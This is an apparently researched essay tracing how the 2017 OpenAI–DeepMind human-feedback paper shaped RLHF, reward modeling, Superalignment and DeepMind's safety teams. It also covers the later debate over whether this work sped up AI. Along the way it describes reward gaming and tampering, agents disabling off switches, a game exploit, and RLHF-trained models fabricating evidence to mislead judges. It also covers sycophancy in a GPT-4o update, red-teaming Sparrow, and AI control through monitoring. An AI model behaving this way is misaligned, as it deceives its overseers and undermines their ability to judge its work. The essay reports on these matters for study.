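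Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and Christiano in 2021, so the company lost the two people who had led the work since before 2017. Leike became head of alignment in 2021 and had to rebuild the team, but he still had Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Ryan Lowe, who had all worked on summaries under Christiano. All three were main authors on the InstructGPT paper, and Lowe and Leike led the project together. The paper also lists Christiano as a main author, with a note that he had left.

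In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Leike and Sutskever that aimed to work out within four years how to align systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, including what it had ordered. Leike said this was far more than OpenAI had invested in alignment before. People working on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, remained responsible for preventing misuse of existing products, so research on future systems now had its own leadership and budget.

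The plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and have it do most of the remaining work. In a podcast interview that summer, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike called scalable oversight "a natural continuation" of learning from human feedback and named debate and amplification among its methods. So his team was pursuing both lines of the earlier work, though he expected that aligning a superintelligent system would eventually take very different techniques.

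OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after ten months, when its two leaders resigned in May 2024, and spread its members across other research groups. Leike wrote as he left that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which suggests that OpenAI had trouble carrying out its 20 percent pledge. Schulman, who co-wrote both the 2016 safety agenda and InstructGPT, took over the alignment work but left for Anthropic that August.

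This arrangement gave up the features that had set Superalignment apart: a single team, its own deadline and a publicly promised share of the company's computing power. OpenAI has since given its board-level Safety and Security Committee more of the formal responsibility for safety. Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, now sits on that committee, so he again has a say in OpenAI's safety work, this time as an overseer rather than the head of a research team.

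### What human feedback does now

In 2023 Leike told both podcasts that human feedback was the main way OpenAI aligned ChatGPT. He said it worked because people could still tell whether an answer was good. He also described a newer use, in which people judged each step of a mathematical solution and a reward model learned from those judgments. He thought it very unclear whether this could compete with rewarding the right final answer.

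OpenAI has since relied much more on automatically checked rewards to train its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, so nobody has to compare the results. Human judgment remains important where no such check exists, for example in deciding whether an answer is clear, helpful or appropriate. OpenAI does not publish how much of its current training depends on human feedback and how much on automatic checks.

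### How much came from the joint paper?

Ziegler and colleagues say they followed the 2017 paper in asking people to choose among outputs, and Ouyang and colleagues cite it, with the Atari sequel, as the origin of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Stiennon and colleagues instead credit their reward model to older research on ranking search results, and mention the joint papers only as related work on simulated environments. Since Christiano led that project, the difference probably reflects how they chose to present the work to language researchers.

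The collaboration's influence is hard to separate from that of the people in it. Christiano and Amodei had both begun working on human oversight before they worked with DeepMind, and Christiano had sketched amplification on his blog in 2016. Debate and amplification therefore look like continuations of a plan the OpenAI researchers already had. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gave them a working method for tasks people can judge, and showed clearly where that method would stop working.

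DeepMind's most lasting contribution to OpenAI's team was probably Leike. He was still at DeepMind in 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues thanked him for comments on their paper, but he later joined OpenAI and became one of the leaders of the InstructGPT project. For that project, Ouyang and colleagues defined alignment as acting in accordance with the user's intentions, a definition they took from a 2018 paper Leike had written with DeepMind colleagues. His work with Christiano and Amodei must have made him an obvious person to hire, though nobody involved has said that this was the reason.

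The joint paper had little influence on other changes. Ziegler and colleagues credit the drift penalty to Natasha Jaques and her co-authors, who had used it to train models of music and dialogue. The team switched to batches because running everything at once was difficult in practice. Most importantly, none of the later results would have been possible without large language models, which already had most of the necessary skills before they were trained on human preferences.

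Products also increasingly influenced the team's work. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were implicitly aligning the models to what those customers valued. They prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but told contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final tests. The move to language also had a research motive. In 2019, before OpenAI had a language product to sell, Ziegler and colleagues argued that amplification and debate would need models that could discuss their work with people.

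Other researchers might well have brought human feedback to language models without the collaboration. In 2019, Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a summarisation model on a reward learned from human ratings, at the same time as Ziegler's team. The case for the joint paper's influence is strongest for OpenAI's safety team. The paper gave the team a tested procedure in 2017, and they kept improving it through a change of leadership that might otherwise have ended the work.

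## How did the work shape DeepMind's safety team?

At DeepMind, Leike and his colleagues expanded the 2017 method into a research programme called reward modeling. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out the plan a month before the Atari sequel appeared at NeurIPS. Three of its six authors, Leike, Martic and Legg, had worked on the 2017 paper. The other three were David Krueger, a DeepMind intern who had been Leike's co-author in 2016, and Tom Everitt and Vishal Maini, who also worked at DeepMind.

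### The assumptions behind reward modeling

The programme addresses what Leike and colleagues call the agent alignment problem, which is how to create agents that behave as the user intends. It depends on two assumptions.

The first assumption is that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough. Most people can work out what others want, and neural networks have learned other concepts that are hard to define, such as what distinguishes a picture of a cat from one of a dog. The second assumption is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. For example, people who can't do a backflip can still recognise one. This assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, since checking a "yes" may take as much work as finding the answer. Leike and colleagues reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than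 to produce.

The first assumption is more doubtful. A network that classifies pets is mostly given ordinary photographs, but an RL agent looks for whatever its reward model scores highly, including situations that the model gets wrong. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do badly on unfamiliar or deliberately altered inputs, but say this does not contradict their assumption. Because of this weakness, a reward model still has to be more reliable than an image classifier.

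As in the 2017 paper, the reward model learns what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it. The user therefore doesn't need to know which actions led to a good result, because the RL algorithm works that out. This separation also lets the agent find solutions that nobody would have demonstrated. The 2018 paper's example is AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which no human would have recommended but which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour.

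Leike and colleagues hoped that a good enough reward model would solve a whole class of problems, such as agents disabling their off switch, causing needless damage or cheating when nobody is watching. They argued that a suitable reward function must exist if acceptable behaviour is possible, since a function could reward the agent only when everything it has done so far is acceptable. This is true but, as they recognised, it proves little, because a system still has to learn that function from a limited number of human answers.

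They also argue that a separate reward model makes an agent easier to trust, because people can check what the agent is trying to achieve. The Atari sequel shows how difficult that check can be, since even reward models that looked accurate had loopholes. In 2019, Leike described one from the game Hero to the Future of Life Institute. The agent stood close to a spider, fired and turned away so that the shot missed. The reward model rewarded it for a hit that seemed about to happen, and the agent could repeat this for as long as the spider lived.

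### Five obstacles

Leike and colleagues list five obstacles to using the method on harder tasks, and suggest ways to overcome each.

| Obstacle | What could go wrong | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | People cannot afford to give enough answers | Learn from existing films and text, or from feedback in ordinary language |
| Feedback distribution | The agent reaches situations unlike those people judged | Keep collecting feedback during training |
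| Reward hacking | The agent exploits errors in the reward model or interferes with it | Train other agents to look for loopholes first |
| Unacceptable outcomes | One mistake does serious harm, such as a cooking robot using poison | Block some actions outright, or have the agent predict results before acting |
| Reward-result gap | The reward is right but the agent fails to learn the right behaviour | Adapt the reward to the agent's weaknesses |

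"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" suggests that existing data might be affordable to use. It estimates that the longer films on the Internet Movie Database total about 500,000 hours, and that people could annotate them all for about $50 million.

They divide reward hacking into two kinds. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward model, as in Hero. They call this possibly the method's greatest weakness. In reward tampering, the agent changes the process that produces the reward, for example by influencing the user's feedback or altering the computer's record of the reward. A more accurate reward model helps with gaming but not necessarily with tampering. For tampering, they suggest an agent that plans ahead and judges each possible future by its current reward model. Such an agent has no reason to rewrite its reward, because doing so wouldn't help it achieve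 its current goals.

### Recursive reward modeling

Reward modeling fails when the user cannot judge the result. Leike and colleagues therefore propose recursive reward modeling, in which the user first trains agents on easier tasks and then uses them to help judge a more capable agent.

The main example in "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" is an agent that writes fantasy novels. The user would have to read two whole books to make a single comparison, so they first train helpers for narrower jobs, such as summarising the plot, checking the grammar, following the characters' development and assessing the flow of the prose. The writing agent then produces two drafts, the helpers report on them, and the user uses the reports to choose the better one. These choices train a reward model, which is used to train the writing agent.

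Judging a helper may be difficult too. For example, someone who has not read the novel cannot easily tell whether a plot summary is accurate. The user could train further helpers to summarise single chapters, and continue until a person can judge every remaining task directly. Training then starts with these simplest tasks and works upwards. In his 2019 interview, Leike added a final step, in which one model learns to predict the judgments that the people and helpers reach together, so that they don't have to examine everything the main agent does.

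The user also has to divide up the evaluation without leaving out anything important. If no helper checks whether the plot contradicts itself, training gives the writer no reason to avoid contradictions. Errors may also accumulate. Suppose each level gets 95 percent of its judgments right and cannot fix mistakes from the level below. After five levels, which Leike thought might be enough for many tasks, only about 77 percent would be right. He said in 2019 that the team had done little work on this question.

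The theoretical case for the proposal comes from complexity theory, where some problems are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. In ordinary reward modeling, the agent looks for a behaviour *x* and the user checks that it satisfies a condition φ, which resembles the logical statement ∃*x* φ(*x*). With a helper, this becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*), where *y* is the helper's response, and each further level adds another quantifier (a "there exists" or a "for all"). This is only an analogy, because people do not check answers as reliably as a mathematical formula can be evaluated.

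Leike and colleagues took that analogy from OpenAI's debate paper, and they describe their proposal as a form of OpenAI's amplification. The two labs continued to influence each other's ideas even where they did not publish together.

In December 2019 Leike said recursive reward modeling was still "only in the idea stage". A useful test needed a task too hard for people to judge but easy enough for the systems of the time to do, and few tasks met both conditions. In 2021 OpenAI researchers, including Leike and Christiano, ran an experiment close to the example of the novel. They trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books by first summarising short sections, so that people could judge a longer summary without reading the book.

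### The rest of the safety group

Reward modeling was only part of DeepMind's safety work. In 2019 Leike led the agent alignment team, one of about three teams in the technical AGI safety group. A second team studied agents' incentives, and a third observed the behaviour of DeepMind's most advanced agents and examined their neural networks to understand how the agents made decisions. Other researchers worked on fairness, formal verification of neural networks, and attacks that use altered inputs. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that DeepMind pursued several approaches because nobody knew which would succeed.

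When Wiblin and Harris asked Leike about the 2017 paper, he called it a "small step" and named other problems he considered important, including safe exploration, side effects and the security of machine-learning systems.

In November 2017, Leike, Martic, Legg and five others published "AI Safety Gridworlds", eight simple games played on small grids. Each game gives the agent a visible reward, while a hidden performance score measures what the designers want. In one game, the agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered. It can water them, or it can step onto a square with a bucket, which makes every tomato look watered without watering any. In another, the agent can press a button that stops people from interrupting it. Two standard deep RL algorithms failed to solve the games satisfactorily.

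The gridworlds use fixed reward functions and no human feedback. They draw on older questions about off switches and side effects, some of which DeepMind's researchers had studied before the collaboration. But as in the 2017 experiments, agents train on one reward and are measured with another.

The incentives team used causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decision can affect its reward. Suppose a person's feedback trains the reward model that supplies an agent's reward, and the agent's actions can influence that feedback. The diagram then has a path from the agent's decision through the person's feedback to the reward, which means the agent may have an incentive to manipulate the person. Everitt, who led much of this research, had studied similar questions under Marcus Hutter, who also supervised Leike's and Legg's PhDs. Researchers could use the theory to identify weaknesses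 in reward modeling, but the theory did not develop out of reward modeling.

### GopherCite and Sparrow

Leike left for OpenAI in early 2021. A year later DeepMind applied human feedback to large language models in two projects, with Geoffrey Irving as a senior author on both. None of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper worked on either project.

The first, GopherCite, came out in March 2022. Jacob Menick and colleagues wanted people to be able to check a model's answers without doing the research themselves. Their 280-billion-parameter model answered factual questions using documents from a search engine and supported each answer with an exact quotation. The researchers trained a reward model on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, then used it both to train GopherCite and to choose the best of many answers to the same question.

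Human raters judged the answers plausible and well supported 80 percent of the time on questions people had typed into Google, and 67 percent on questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The model could decline to answer when the reward model gave its best answer a low score. When it declined a third of the questions, the figures for the rest rose to 90 and 80 percent. But an accurately quoted source can still be wrong, for instance if it is an advertisement. Menick and colleagues found this problem when they tested the model on questions designed to draw out common misconceptions.

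Sparrow, a chatbot with 70 billion parameters, followed in September 2022. Amelia Glaese and colleagues replaced a general request for harmless answers with 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be human. In some conversations, people chose the best of several replies. In others, they tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and then reported whether it had. One kind of reward model learned to predict which replies people preferred, and another estimated the chance that a reply broke a rule. The team used both to train Sparrow with RL.

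Sparrow broke a rule 8 percent of the time when people tried to trick it, about a third as often as the same underlying model with only a written prompt. It supported its answers to factual questions with good evidence 78 percent of the time. It could still show bias across many conversations, which is hard to catch with rules about individual replies.

GopherCite and Sparrow both made answers easier for people to judge, as recursive reward modeling was meant to do. GopherCite supported its answers with quotations, and Sparrow divided one broad judgment into many narrow ones. But neither project trained separate models to help people judge the answers. With GopherCite, people saw only the evidence that the model itself had selected.

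### Amplified oversight

DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. According to *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, a notice from early 2025, the current AGI safety and alignment team grew out of two earlier teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. Irving had led Scalable Alignment, and Leike's old team was probably a predecessor of Alignment.

In April 2025 the group published "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", a long position paper with Rohin Shah as first author. Its 30 authors included Legg and Everitt from the 2018 paper. The paper recommends amplified oversight, which tries to bring human judgments as close as possible to those of a person who understood all of an AI system's reasons for its output and had unlimited time to think. Debate is one way to do this. Like recursive reward modeling, amplified oversight uses AI to help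 people judge AI, but it doesn't specify how the AI helpers should be arranged.

The group has also developed a method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that does not require people to notice the cheating. Shah explained it to 80,000 Hours in the interview reproduced in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*. Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary RL, it can learn to write easy tests because they lead to a higher reward later. With the group's method, an overseer rewards each step according to how useful it looks for the future, and the later result does not affect the reward for the tests. The model therefore has no incentive to write bad tests, even if the overseer could not detect the trick.

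However, the overseer may also reject a brilliant step that looks bad. Shah accepts that the method would lose some moves like AlphaGo's, which Leike and colleagues had wanted reward modeling to allow. Because the method rewards each step separately, it is closer to Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents than to the 2017 method.

The 2025 paper's second line of defence, after training, is to treat an AI system like an employee who might be disloyal, by limiting its access to computers and monitoring what it does. Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that this approach, known as AI control, would probably be the basis for arguing that internal use of Google's Gemini models was safe from misalignment in the medium term. He credited Redwood Research, an outside organisation, with the most useful ideas for evaluating it.

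### The team in 2026

Shah now heads the AGI safety and alignment team. The 2025 notice also lists Anca Dragan, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr as leaders, with Legg as executive sponsor. In August 2024, a team member estimated in the discussion of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that the team had 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted. It had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and another 37 percent in the first part of 2024.

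Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team now focuses more on "landing things in production". Shah had told Wiblin that his team already had plenty of ideas and that adding them to Gemini was harder, because a change that improves safety may slow the model down or make it worse in other languages. He therefore needed a higher ratio of software engineers to researchers than before.

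The team also wants AI systems to keep writing out their reasoning in a form people can read, and Shah and Dragan argued for this in an essay for the DeepMind Institute. By mid-September 2026, two of the team's researchers, Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, had left and warned publicly about the pace of AI development, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). Engels joined METR, which evaluates AI systems.

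### What DeepMind would have done anyway

The joint paper had its clearest effect on Leike's team. In their 2018 proposal for reward modeling, Leike and colleagues cite it as a working prototype, as evidence that agents can learn from a reward model without exploiting it, and as a warning that feedback must continue during training. They could have made the proposal without those experiments, but with much less evidence that the approach worked with deep RL.

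DeepMind would almost certainly have had a safety team without the collaboration, since it had one before the paper came out and Legg had been worried about AGI for years. Its work on incentives and off switches also began separately. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside survey, lists seven current safety groups, of which amplified oversight most clearly continues the work on human feedback. Another still studies causal incentives.

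The 2017 paper's influence on GopherCite and Sparrow is harder to establish. Menick and colleagues, who developed GopherCite, call their method "reinforcement learning from human preferences", nearly the title of the 2017 paper. But by 2022 OpenAI had shown that human feedback worked for language models, and Irving had helped with that research before he moved to DeepMind. The 2017 paper probably influenced both projects mainly through OpenAI's later work.

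In 2019 Leike said that OpenAI was concentrating on language models and systems that answer questions, while his team at DeepMind wanted to train agents that act in the world. His team was then using reward modeling to teach agents to follow instructions phrased like spoken language in 3D environments, and he said the method had handled every problem they had tried. OpenAI's focus led to a widely used product sooner. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public two months after DeepMind presented Sparrow as a research model.

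The labs also organised the work differently. OpenAI set up Superalignment with a public deadline and dissolved it after ten months. DeepMind spread its effort over several approaches and kept Legg in a senior role throughout. Shah is sceptical of fixed promises because the best plan changes as research advances, and he told Wiblin that companies can abandon such promises. He usually plans between three months and five years ahead, and does not try to solve every problem of superintelligence in advance.

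## Did the work make AI safer?

The dispute has been more about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the later name for the whole family of methods, than about the 2017 paper. It mixes several questions. Someone can think the method makes chatbots behave better and still regret that it helped to sell them. The method may also have mattered a great deal even if the collaboration between the two labs made little difference.

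### The case for starting with a simple method

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano published *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, an essay defending his work on human feedback at OpenAI. He had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align a system was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences, perhaps with help from AI, and train it to act in ways they rated highly. He expected this to run into trouble because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could do harm faster than anyone could respond.

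Before 2017, most researchers Christiano talked to thought human judgments were too expensive to train on, so they took no interest in what might go wrong if systems were trained that way. His more ambitious schemes, such as amplification, also needed systems to learn from expensive judgments, so he set out to remove that objection first. He considered using only synthetic feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

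Christiano argues that researchers learn more about a method's failures by building it than by predicting them. He adds that much of the earlier alignment research was necessary only if learning from people took an impractical number of judgments. Leike was more hopeful, telling 80,000 Hours in 2023 that he thought alignment was tractable partly because the 2017 project and InstructGPT had succeeded. When a method works better than its inventors expected, that is some evidence that the problem is easier than they feared. But both projects used tasks on which people could usually tell good results from bad, and Leike expected the harder problems to start on tasks where people can't.

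Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) is the most detailed criticism. Ngo worked at both labs, and in 2019 he did research with Leike and Martic at DeepMind. He points out that Christiano, Irving and Leike all justified human feedback as a first step towards better oversight, but says that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came". That is a little harsh, since researchers have tested summarizing books by combining summaries of their sections, and have improved the theory of debate. Still, OpenAI was using ordinary human feedback in its products by 2022, when debate and amplification were still research projects.

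Christiano had conceded part of this point three years earlier, in the discussion below his essay. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He found one argument against his work's impact most compelling, which was that most follow-up methods had not worked well at GPT-3's scale. Safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop human feedback and spent the time on ideas that suited smaller models. This weakens only the case for doing the work early.

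Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended the order of the work in a reply to *What just happened?*. He argued that researchers needed results from the simpler method for comparison. If they had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debating helped or only the human labels did. In the same discussion, a commenter quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic than Christiano, praising one product of this research, OpenAI's 2020 experiment on optimizing a learned reward too far.

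### What human feedback corrects, and what it can hide

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys the method's weaknesses at length. It also lists advantages, such as less reward hacking than with a crude hand-written formula.

In their survey, Casper and colleagues distinguish tractable problems, which better use of human feedback could solve, from fundamental ones, which would need a different method or additional safeguards. The tractable problems include careless mistakes by human judges and limits on what they can see, as with OpenAI's robot hand. They consider it a fundamental problem that people cannot judge difficult work well and that a system can exploit this. In one study they cite, people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time.

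Language models have since failed in ways similar to both failures that the labs showed in 2017, the endless rallies in Pong and the robot hand that only seemed to grasp. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite a case like the Pong failure, in which a model exploited a reward learned from votes on a question-and-answer site by writing longer and worse answers. They consider this less harmful than a model misleading the people judging its outputs, because people can reject an output they recognise as bad.

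Wen and colleagues trained two small language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to find out whether ordinary training could produce the more harmful kind. One read passages of about 5,000 tokens and answered questions on them, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on careful, untimed judgments of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest.

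The researchers then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges assessed outputs for 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They earned more for correct decisions.

| | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
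|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models hardly became more accurate. In the first row, the judges ended up less accurate than a coin toss between the two answers. The reading model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to defend wrong answers with consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and could pass all the judges' own tests while being wrong.

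This is strong evidence that human feedback can make errors harder to find, but it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial models. The models were small, and the judges had little time. The programming result is less direct evidence because a program, rather than a person, supplied the reward. The reading result is stronger because both reward models learned from people's preferences, and the people whose judgments trained one of them had no time limit.

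The problem is harder to detect because nobody had trained these models to deceive. Wen and colleagues tried a technique for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had scored 99.3 percent on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance, which is 50 percent, on the programs in this study.

Flattery is a related problem. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it agree with users and praise them excessively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The incident is evidence against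 training on users' momentary approval, but it also suggests that a better-designed reward had been preventing the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the company's release checks did not include a specific test for flattery.

Users may object less to flattery than to an obvious mistake. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers made people surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it, yet participants rated those answers as better. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to favour flattery. However, the study does not show how much of the models' flattery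 came from training on human feedback. Casper and colleagues had noted two years earlier that models also flatter before such training, and that it was unclear how much the training contributed.

Some critics conclude that the method hides misalignment instead of removing it, because it trains away only what looks bad. Christiano accepts that some bad behaviour looks fine, but replies that researchers can still study models without this training, or train a model with a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. Wen and colleagues later did almost exactly the second, with hurried judges as the weak overseer and answers from untimed experts as the check. Their study supports the critics by confirming the danger, but it also supports Christiano by showing that researchers can use the method to produce a realistic example of the problem and measure the damage. Such checks protect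 the public only if companies run them before a release and act on the results.

A further objection is that a model that only predicts human text is safer, because its behaviour stays close to what people might plausibly write. A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that human feedback removes this safeguard. Christiano answered that most of the changes the commenter described came from training on written examples, which also involves only prediction. He worried more that a system selected for high reward might disempower people to get it. He thought that human feedback was probably no more dangerous than other ways of making an equally useful model, but said he was uncertain and that someone would have to test it.

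The evidence so far supports using human feedback when people can recognise a bad result, such as an insult or an ignored instruction. When they cannot, more training on their approval can make the results worse.

### Did publishing the method speed up AI?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued against Christiano in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He said that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and attributed at least half of that to human feedback. An estimate by the financial firm UBS that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months led him to raise his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

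Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to other causes. ChatGPT was free, easy to use and built for conversation, and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought OpenAI would have had much the same success by training the model to imitate good dialogues. As evidence, he cited the modest difference between two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had used RL on a learned reward to train only the second. But according to another commenter, the first model had learned to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened without human feedback, since both models depended on human judgments. OpenAI may also have trained them on different data.

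Habryka's best example was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft launched in its Bing search engine in February 2023, which soon became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. He relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RL from human feedback, and he called the result "economically unviable". Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without such training did not. The example suggests that human feedback was important for making a chatbot that a large company could safely release under its own name, but it is only one case and its cause is disputed.

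In *What just happened?*, Ngo supports Habryka by citing the smallest InstructGPT model's win over a much larger GPT-3. He says the larger model had already trained on written answers, which would make this a direct test of Christiano's alternative. But Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as a comparison with GPT-3 itself. Beth Barnes also pointed out that InstructGPT had been trained to please the same contractors who judged it, and Ngo later agreed that allowing for this might greatly reduce its advantage.

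Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, gave better support for the claim that human feedback mattered commercially when he spoke about Sparrow. Ngo quotes him as saying that he had expected the approach to fail because it seemed too easy, and that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Hassabis had no obvious reason to exaggerate the importance of a method that had made a rival's product famous.

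Christiano and Habryka disagreed less by the end of their exchange. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, so his $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of the total. Christiano accepted that figure. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. If human feedback deserves half the credit, as Habryka thought, his estimate implies that it brought AGI forward by at least one or two months. Christiano later guessed that all his work on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

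These numbers are guesses about events that nobody can rerun. They also leave out Habryka's biggest stated worry besides the lost time, that more companies would join the race and make regulation harder. The later boom makes both men's figures look less certain. Ngo cites an estimate that investment in AI accounted for 39 percent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. If ChatGPT caused much of that boom, $10 billion is far too low, but if falling costs and better models would have caused it anyway, ChatGPT mostly made it happen sooner.

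Much therefore depends on whether someone else would soon have done the same work. Christiano thought so. He said that Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have found this method or another just as good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued strongly enough that human feedback would speed up commercialisation. He added that the only other leading lab with a similar system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. But Florian Böhm's 2019 work on summaries was done outside this circle, so the method would probably have reached language models anyway, though perhaps a year or two later.

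One commenter told Christiano that if others would have done the work anyway, his own contribution was neutral at best. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters a lot and is the main effect of most science. That is a good answer, but it also applies to the harms, because if safety researchers gained from having the method early, companies did too. Christiano accepts this and argues that the harm was small, partly because so little work on reducing the risks was under way in 2018 that losing a week of it mattered very little.

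Christiano also argued in 2023 that holding back an easy improvement carries its own risk, because developers may later adopt it all at once, when more computing power is available and the change is more abrupt. Researchers call this an overhang. Ngo objects that safety researchers have used the same argument to justify speeding up almost every part of AI development, leaving hardly any bottleneck that could slow it later. Marks, who defends most of Christiano's reasoning, agrees that the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

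Marks's broader defence is that progress on alignment will always make AI easier to sell, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. An assistant that ignores its instructions, for example, is both unsafe and useless. *Safetywashing*, a paper on how researchers measure safety, found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it tested correlated closely with general ability, including those for alignment with human preferences, according to one of its authors in the same discussion. So when a model trained on human feedback scores better on such a test, the improvement may have little to do with safety in particular.

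Ngo says that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, so he does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and he declined when Marks asked him for a proper accounting of the benefits. His main charge is that safety researchers used such speculation to excuse what they already wanted to do. His history is therefore stronger as an account of how safety research became product development than as evidence about the net effect. Irving, who worked on human feedback at both labs, has written that safety work inside the labs both improves safety and speeds up AI, and that he thought the arguments for doing it were often correct but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

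These estimates all concern either ChatGPT or several years of Christiano's work. ChatGPT came after five more years of research and used a far larger model than the 2017 paper did, so publishing the paper can have caused only a small part of any acceleration that followed.

### Did it matter that two labs did it?

Christiano's account of the project's origins suggests that OpenAI would have done it without DeepMind. He describes planning it when he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017 and discussing its design with Amodei, and he does not mention DeepMind when explaining why he did it. Collaborating with DeepMind probably improved the paper and brought it more attention, but the method did not depend on the collaboration.

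The collaboration also did little to make the labs trust each other. In a reply to *What just happened?*, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who joined in 2018, wrote that distrust of other labs was the default and that staff gained more socially by expressing it than by pushing for safety work that involved coordination. They said this improved over time, partly because of early work by Leike and Krakovna. One person's memory of one department is limited evidence, but it fits the lack of a third joint paper.

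Safety researchers moving between the labs also spread competitive pressure. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, Irving arrived at DeepMind knowing that OpenAI had language models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He could not reveal this, but he told his new colleagues that they had to do better, and in 2020 he helped start the company's first large language model. By Ngo's account, others at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than the company's agents. They may have been right, but Irving's arrival also helped bring DeepMind into a race it had not known about.

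Ngo's most serious criticism of the labs' safety researchers is that they failed to coordinate when it mattered. In 2022 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each built a chatbot using human feedback, and researchers concerned about alignment helped build all three. He suspects that the people who launched ChatGPT told themselves somebody else would launch a chatbot if they did not, even though the most likely alternative was another group of safety researchers using the same justification. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until after ChatGPT was out. The researchers of 2017 had not tried to agree on when a lab should withhold a working system, and there is no sign that their collaboration made such an agreement easier five years later.
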